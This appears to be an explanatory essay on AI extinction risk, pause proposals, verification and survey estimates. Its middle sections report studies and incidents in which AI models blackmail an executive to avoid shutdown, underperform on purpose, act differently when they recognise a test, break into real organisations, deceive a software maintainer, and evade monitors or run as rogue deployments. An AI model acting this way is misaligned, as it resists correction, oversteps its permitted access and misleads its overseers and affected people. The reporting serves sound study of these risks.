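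AI Impacts, a research group, asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei don't simply agree on a pause: "What exactly is the difficulty?" One difficulty is that competitors who agree to limit their output may break competition law, which is why Amodei wants the government's help. Other companies would also have to join, and in August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

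Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would first widen the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the two countries were equally advanced, both would be rational to keep advancing. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A country 18 months ahead could spend six months on safety and still be a year ahead.

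This agrees with the finding that near-equal racers take the greatest risks. But the measures that widen the lead may persuade China that the United States wants to dominate it, which would make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident information with Beijing.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for international work on slowing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. Others think the United States could begin by limiting its own AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw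 on. *America First* goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese progress does depend so much on American models, stopping alone would be less of a disadvantage than the example assumes, but the argument fails if Chinese companies can keep advancing without those models.

In his November essay Amodei called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve other AI systems. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. The proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying part of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

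Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntarily promised wait of 14 days absurdly short. He imagines that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add at most 84 days. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei says is needed. The voluntary promise would therefore fall far short, while the law might come close if everyone obeyed it.

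### Checking that nobody cheats

An agreement is worth little if either side can break it secretly. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because they could detect only atmospheric tests from a distance. Amodei compares his speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei himself thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

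Counting the hardware is easier. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with declared ones. But if better methods let developers build frontier AI with far fewer chips, a small hidden site might be enough.

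Imperfect inspection can be enough to deter cheating. In the worked example, suppose A catches B cheating early enough to resume the race on equal terms, so that B expects 0.42 instead of 0.85. B then gains by cheating only if the chance of being caught is below about 65 percent. If A finds out too late to catch up, even certain detection would not deter B. Kokotajlo's plan therefore includes ways to undo a cheat's gains, such as switches that let each country disable new computing power the other has built.

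Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about information suggests that inspections could also make racing more tempting if they revealed how close a rival was to overtaking. Inspectors would therefore need to report whether a country was keeping its promises without disclosing how advanced its research was.

There may also be little time to build any of this. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a president would have to make decisions about China and verification in a hurry, with whatever tools existed, without a years-long process to set up a technical bureaucracy.

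Before Trump met Xi in September 2026, the former Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin urged them to work towards an AI Cooperation Treaty, according to The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late*. On 25 September the United States announced more modest steps: a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his November essay.

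A channel for reporting incidents could help indirectly, even though it does not limit anyone's research, because each government would learn about the other's accidents as well as its own. If those reports persuaded both governments that losing control was more likely or more harmful than they had thought, both would find a pause more attractive, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

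## Whether AI systems already act against their developers' wishes

A pause looks more attractive the more likely a loss of control seems, and the most direct evidence of that likelihood is how existing AI systems behave. The weakest evidence comes from situations that researchers invented, and the strongest comes from cases in which AI agents broke into real organisations or deceived real people.

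### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional company and access to its email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their assigned goal.

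Telling the models not to do such things helped but did not stop them entirely. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 37 percent of runs when explicitly instructed not to.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the secret, set the deadline and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic knew of no similar case outside a test. The models may also have been continuing a familiar plot from the fiction in their training data. The study does show that models trained separately by rival companies would take a harmful route to a goal when it was the obvious one available, even after being told not to.

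The other major study of that year, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on the study. In one test, OpenAI's o3 read that a model might not be released if it did too well on a chemistry exam, and answered some questions wrongly on purpose.

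Across the tests, o3 took covert actions 13 percent of the time. The researchers then trained it to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and the rate fell to 0.4 percent. This is good evidence for critics who say developers can correct bad behaviour once they find it. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and when the researchers suppressed this reasoning, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it might be in a test.

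### Models that recognise a test

The blackmail study found the same effect. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with under 7 percent where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

Newer models are better at spotting tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. In November 2026, Uzay Girit and two colleagues reported in METR's *Notes* that they had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

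A model that can recognise a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, but a system would need this ability to do what Carlsmith worried about, which is to behave well in training in order to be released. The ability also makes good test results less reassuring, since a model that recognises the alignment tests could pass them all and still behave differently in use. Bad results are less reliable too, because a model may play along with a scenario it takes to be fictional. Real events partly avoid this problem, although most of those known so far began as tests.

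### Real targets in 2026

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

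That is 58 percent of the agents, but they were reading each other's messages, so this is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 independent decisions. The figure therefore doesn't mean that any one agent has a 58 percent chance of doing such a thing. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

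On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured those tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software published by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Calculating the rate of such breaches would require knowing how many comparable tests Anthropic had run.

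Another case occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had invented false identities and used them to press a real person, a volunteer who maintains public software, to accept malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, links to a report on the test.

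The same site summarises an Axios report that Claude got round a paywall, without being asked, while Anthropic was using it for an internal statistics project. Claude was collecting vote totals from the state of Georgia, and Anthropic said that the model had not reached any voter's individual record. The harm was trivial, but the incident is informative because it happened during ordinary office work, not a test.

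### What the agents were after

People who fear extinction see these events as an early, small version of the failure they predicted. The agents had a narrow goal and sought access, information and allies that helped them reach it, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. If agents will break into a company to learn how a test grades them, more capable agents with larger goals might take much more.

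The other reading is that people built the tests badly and the agents pursued a score. If an agent is told to break into practice machines and a configuration error connects it to real ones, it may simply be following its instructions when it breaks into those. METR's finding about the scoring program does not suggest that the Hugging Face agents wanted power for its own sake or had plans beyond the test. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, with stronger isolation, tighter permissions and scoring that rewards the intended behaviour.

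Bad configuration explains how an agent could reach a real company better than it explains why the agent attacked one. It doesn't account for 700 agents agreeing on where to go. The Georgia case is also hard to blame on a test. So the second reading is most convincing for Anthropic's breaches and least convincing for Hugging Face.

The lack of a wish for power is weak evidence against the concern, because the extinction argument never required one. The boat that drove in circles had no such wish either. Mother Jones describes the Hugging Face attack as a prominent example of models putting high scores above what their designers want, which is close to the definition of misalignment. The critics make a stronger point about how limited the goal was. Agents that care only about the current test have little reason to hide for years or to resist being switched off afterwards, and the most dangerous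 scenarios require systems that would do both.

These incidents are therefore fairly strong evidence that developers do not reliably get the behaviour they intend, and that agents sometimes cross clear boundaries to finish a task. But they are weak evidence that any current system has lasting aims of its own.

### Whether agents could act without anyone knowing

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff study their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

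METR judged that agents could do this, but did not claim to have caught any doing it. Continuing is also much harder than starting. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that the tester placed inside Anthropic found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process, which for now kept them from doing meaningful damage.

Companies also monitor their agents, but this monitoring has had faults. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found vulnerabilities in the system as it was until 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not confirmed this.

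In the spring of 2026, the agents were harmless in large part because they were incompetent. How long incompetence will prevent harm depends on how quickly the models improve and whether they have begun to speed up their own improvement.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the company's use of AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can check.

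The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. If a model line gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, it would be improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The result depends a good deal on the choice of models and methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
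|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

Bot Mutiny notes at least two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, so they measure further gains less well.

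METR was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for doubt. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. It could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress again.

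Employees' own estimates were far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, doing the rest 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.85 times as fast.

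AI mostly assisted people with the research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers saw signs that this might change soon. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. The report therefore does not refute Thorstad's point that research may get harder as it advances, but it does make the problem of slow institutions more pressing.

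### Anthropic's lower figure

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, not with its pace without AI, which is why the two findings seem to conflict.

Both could be right under METR's central figures. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, its pace without that extra help would be 1.2. AI would then have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is still short of double. METR's estimate was also for October, two months and at least one new model later.

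Even so, METR thought the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

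### The redacted evidence

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. In the spring study of four companies, by contrast, redactions left out almost nothing important to METR's conclusions.

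Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

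His reason is sensible if the danger is real, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Critics question how independent METR can be when companies decide whether to give it access. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic of runaway acceleration who thought the report "is missing too much". During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they let it use their models for free. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

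None of this shows that the estimate is wrong. METR itself published the job offer, the dropped check and the redactions, and had a colleague without the conflict review the co-author's work. But a reader who doubts the estimate cannot settle the matter by looking at the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi, who is himself alarmed, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. He also concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

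Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, provide some independent evidence from tests of public models, conducted for METR, on abilities useful in AI research. They found that these abilities are also improving rapidly and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. This supports the view that the abilities needed for faster research are improving, but it does not show how much faster any company's research has become.

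Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's study of its own progress, also published in November, found only a small increase in pace on a measure similar to METR's, although many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The study contained more data than the public version of METR's report. Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, but some of the methods METR tried put Anthropic's acceleration as low as 1.1 times, so the two companies may differ less than the headline figures suggest.

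## Whether losing control of AI would lead to extinction

AI systems could take control away from people without everyone dying. Among more than eight billion people, some could feed themselves even if electricity, trade and government all failed. A system that tried to kill everyone would also have to keep its own computers running, a job that people do today. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of the possible causes, finds that human extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

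### What RAND examined

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

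RAND researchers looked first at nuclear war. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and the team judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. People are too scattered for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

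Engineered disease was harder to dismiss, although a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would shut themselves off, so an AI would have to find and kill the people in them after the society that ran its power stations had collapsed. The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

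Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. RAND called the industrial gas scenario a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would add. Whoever made the gases would also have to hide a vast industrial effort from the world's governments.

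The report adds that a catastrophe could lead to extinction without killing everyone at once, because a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

In RAND's analysis, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. On whether AI will one day kill us all, he writes that "it is not absurd to say it could."

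### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not have to kill everyone in a single campaign. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control by similar means could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period.

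An AI that already governed would find two of RAND's four requirements easier to meet. It would have less need to hide, and it could order people to build the machines that would replace them. In RAND's analysis, some people survive partly because they can isolate themselves while the AI's power supply fails, but neither protection would be reliable against an AI that had decades to prepare.

The comparison with Rotterdam is less helpful on whether control would last. The Dutch government continued the war from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation within five years. Nobody outside could rescue a world under AI control, but an AI would also have to subdue every country. Almost all the Dutch survived the surrender, so the example shows that an attacker can gain control while killing few people, but it gives no reason to expect extinction afterwards.

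### Separating the ways humanity could lose its future

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to distinguish these claims. Their paper, which they call a failure-mode analysis, traces how harm could spread and which safeguards would have to fail. In one route, an AI-related failure causes serious harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe it can't recover from. The other route is gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a disaster.

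They treat irreversible collapse, in which some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation, as a third outcome alongside extinction and disempowerment.

Their probability formula adds the two routes together:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

Here "disaster" means a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the chance of a disaster is 10 percent and Q is 80 percent, the first route, through a disaster, contributes 2 percent. If the gradual route, a permanent loss without a disaster, adds 3 percent, the total chance of a permanent loss is 5 percent. Now suppose humanity has a 98 percent chance of avoiding extinction after a disaster, and the gradual route kills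 nobody. The chance of extinction is then 0.2 percent, a twenty-fifth of the total.

RAND's work is mainly relevant to the 98 percent. It gives reasons to think people would survive terrible disasters, but it does not address the 3 percent.

The safeguards in the first route may also fail together. A working government helps to stop a disaster and helps survivors rebuild, so losing it would weaken both safeguards. Anyone who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk.

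### How people could lose influence without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of the second route. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need workers. Governments likewise need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

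If AI did nearly all of this work, people could still vote and shop, but governments and firms would have much less reason to keep them healthy, educated or content. States that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems would not be enough.

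They distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people may still live well, from an absolute loss, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer while AI makes most decisions and controls a growing share of resources | AI-run industry outbids people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
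| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little influence | Ideas that harm people spread because they no longer need human followers |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems write and apply most of the law | The state treats its citizens as a risk to manage |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could find it hard to stop the loss of control even if they noticed it, because a firm or country that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. They also argue that some remedies would only create a similar problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

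Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society is unlikely to slide into disaster without serious opposition. The public dispute of September 2026 gives his argument some support, because people were arguing about slowing AI while it still depended on them in many ways.

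Resistance could also come too late. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd matters only if the government relies on soldiers. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest for the early years, when people still have this leverage, but the change may also be hardest to recognise then. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. To most workers, that would look like ordinary competition from better-equipped colleagues. Jedlička also thinks that fear and expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

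Whether the loss would be permanent is harder to establish. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a society that hands a skill over to AI. In the model, people relearn a skill in proportion to how much of it they still have, so they hardly recover once they have almost none. The paper presents its critical threshold as a hypothesis, since current evidence supports only the rates at which skills decay. The model's assumption about relearning is also questionable, because people can relearn some lost skills from books and recordings. The loss of political influence might last longer than the loss of skill, if those in charge did not want people to regain that influence.

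### Death as a side effect

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that RAND looked for the wrong thing, because a superintelligence could kill everyone without wanting them dead, and might use a method people haven't foreseen. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by clearing land for farms and towns.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whose 2024 essay Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes how extinction could happen gradually. Companies automate one industry after another until machines can maintain themselves without people, and humanity dies from pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. Critch's personal estimate of the chance of this is very high, at 50 percent, in addition to other risks from AI. Critch thinks the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

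RAND found that extinction would not be plausible in any of its three scenarios unless somebody intended it. For greenhouse gases, RAND reasoned that the producer would have to hide the work from people who would otherwise stop it. If people could no longer stop it, the producer would not need to hide it, and the same gases could build up as waste without any intent to cause extinction. RAND's finding about intent therefore depends partly on people still being in control, which is what is in dispute.

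A side effect on this scale would still take time. If AI-run industry used 1 percent of the world's land and energy and doubled its share every five years, it would use 16 percent after 20 years and 64 percent after 30. People would have two decades to notice the trend and object. A much faster doubling would shorten that period, and noticing the trend would not help people who had already lost control.

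### Which parts of this reply can be tested

However many methods RAND studied, a critic could say that a superintelligence would find another, and no test could rule that out. A reader commenting on the Observatory's reply made this complaint and asked for one example of a strategy RAND had missed. The Observatory had already conceded that its scenario was speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

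RAND's three routes can't set an upper limit on the danger, because an AI might use a method nobody has thought of. Even a careful list of the world's deadliest weapons in 1900 would have left out the atomic bomb. But a new weapon would still need materials, energy and time, and there may also be defences nobody has thought of.

Other parts of the reply are easier to check. Investigators can find out how many people a mine, a power station or a chip factory needs, and whether that number is falling towards zero. They can measure how much land and electricity AI uses, and how much of national income still goes to workers. They can also test AI systems for the abilities a takeover would require. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by Axios, judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long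 periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The last step in the argument, that losing control of AI would kill everyone, is the hardest to test because it rests on an inference about the goals of systems nobody has built. Those goals would determine whether a system with unchallenged power left people enough land, food and clean air. Even current models' behaviour is hard to interpret when they recognise that they are being tested, and direct evidence would come only after people had lost the power to act on it.

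### If people would survive

If people would survive a permanent loss of control, Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans would be wrong, and "extinction" would be a misleading name for the danger. Carlsmith's calculation would hardly change, because his premises end with disempowerment. Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment would still cover a real danger, but the extinction would not happen.

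How bad that future would be depends partly on what people value. Kulveit and colleagues call even a comfortable version an "enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer choose what to do with the world's resources. Someone who cares mainly about health, friendship and freedom from poverty might think a comfortable version no worse than the present, or even better, and could reasonably be much less alarmed by a 5 percent chance of it than by a 5 percent chance of extinction. Few people would be so unconcerned about absolute disempowerment, in which they might struggle to get food.

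Even if people lived comfortably after losing control of AI, their survival would depend on systems they could not correct. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that those systems caused human extinction, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years would be about 63 percent. The yearly risk might fall towards zero if the systems were stable and reliably treated people well, but people could not ensure this or respond if the systems changed.

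Doubts about extinction therefore count heavily against predictions that everyone will be dead within a decade or two. They count much less against the concern that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, because that could happen even if no weapon could reach every survivor and the machines at first needed people to keep them running.

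## What the probability estimates are worth

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability they gave was for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

### What AI researchers answered

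AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected responses from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts had written to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15 percent responded. It asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random. The general question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second was how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause those outcomes, and the third was the general question with a limit of 100 years.

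The general question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. If nine people answer 5 percent and a tenth answers 95 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is 14 percent.

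AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited responded, or 10 percent, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It reports that the median on the general question was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

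| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Respondents in 2016 answered a slightly different question, about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as an example. Zhang and colleagues found a median of only 2 percent on a similar question in another survey, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

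The doubling of the median in 2024 overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few of them change their minds. If 48 people in 100 answer 10 percent or more and the other 52 answer 5 percent or less, the median is 5 percent. It rises to 10 percent if four of the 52 change their answer to 10 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question. In 2024 the figure for all three questions together was 51 percent.

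The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 answers were at or below 1 percent and a quarter were at or above 25 percent. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", so an outsider has no consensus to defer to.

These researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In 2024, 34 percent said faster global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 percent said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so comparing the two results does not show how far opinion has moved.

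### Why so few researchers name extinction as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict these surveys. The team, at University College London, analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or job losses (7.1 percent).

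Both results can be true because Grace's survey asked for a probability and the London survey asked for a single greatest worry. Suppose a researcher sees a 5 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe and a 95 percent chance that it puts millions of people out of work. If she can name only one worry, she may well choose jobs. If every researcher answered this way, the median in Grace's survey would be 5 percent, and nobody in the London survey would name existential risk.

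Grace's respondents show the same pattern. In 2024, 83 percent thought false information made with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment was 10 percent.

The 3.4 percent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. With both included, the total is at most 8.4 percent, because one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, so extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers.

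O'Donovan and colleagues go further and infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Their own data make this doubtful, since 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. A person can expect very powerful AI and still worry most about criminals using it.

### Forecasters with a track record

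Publishing research on AI does not make someone good at predicting the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to compare specialists with superforecasters. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could win prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the specialists' was 3 percent.

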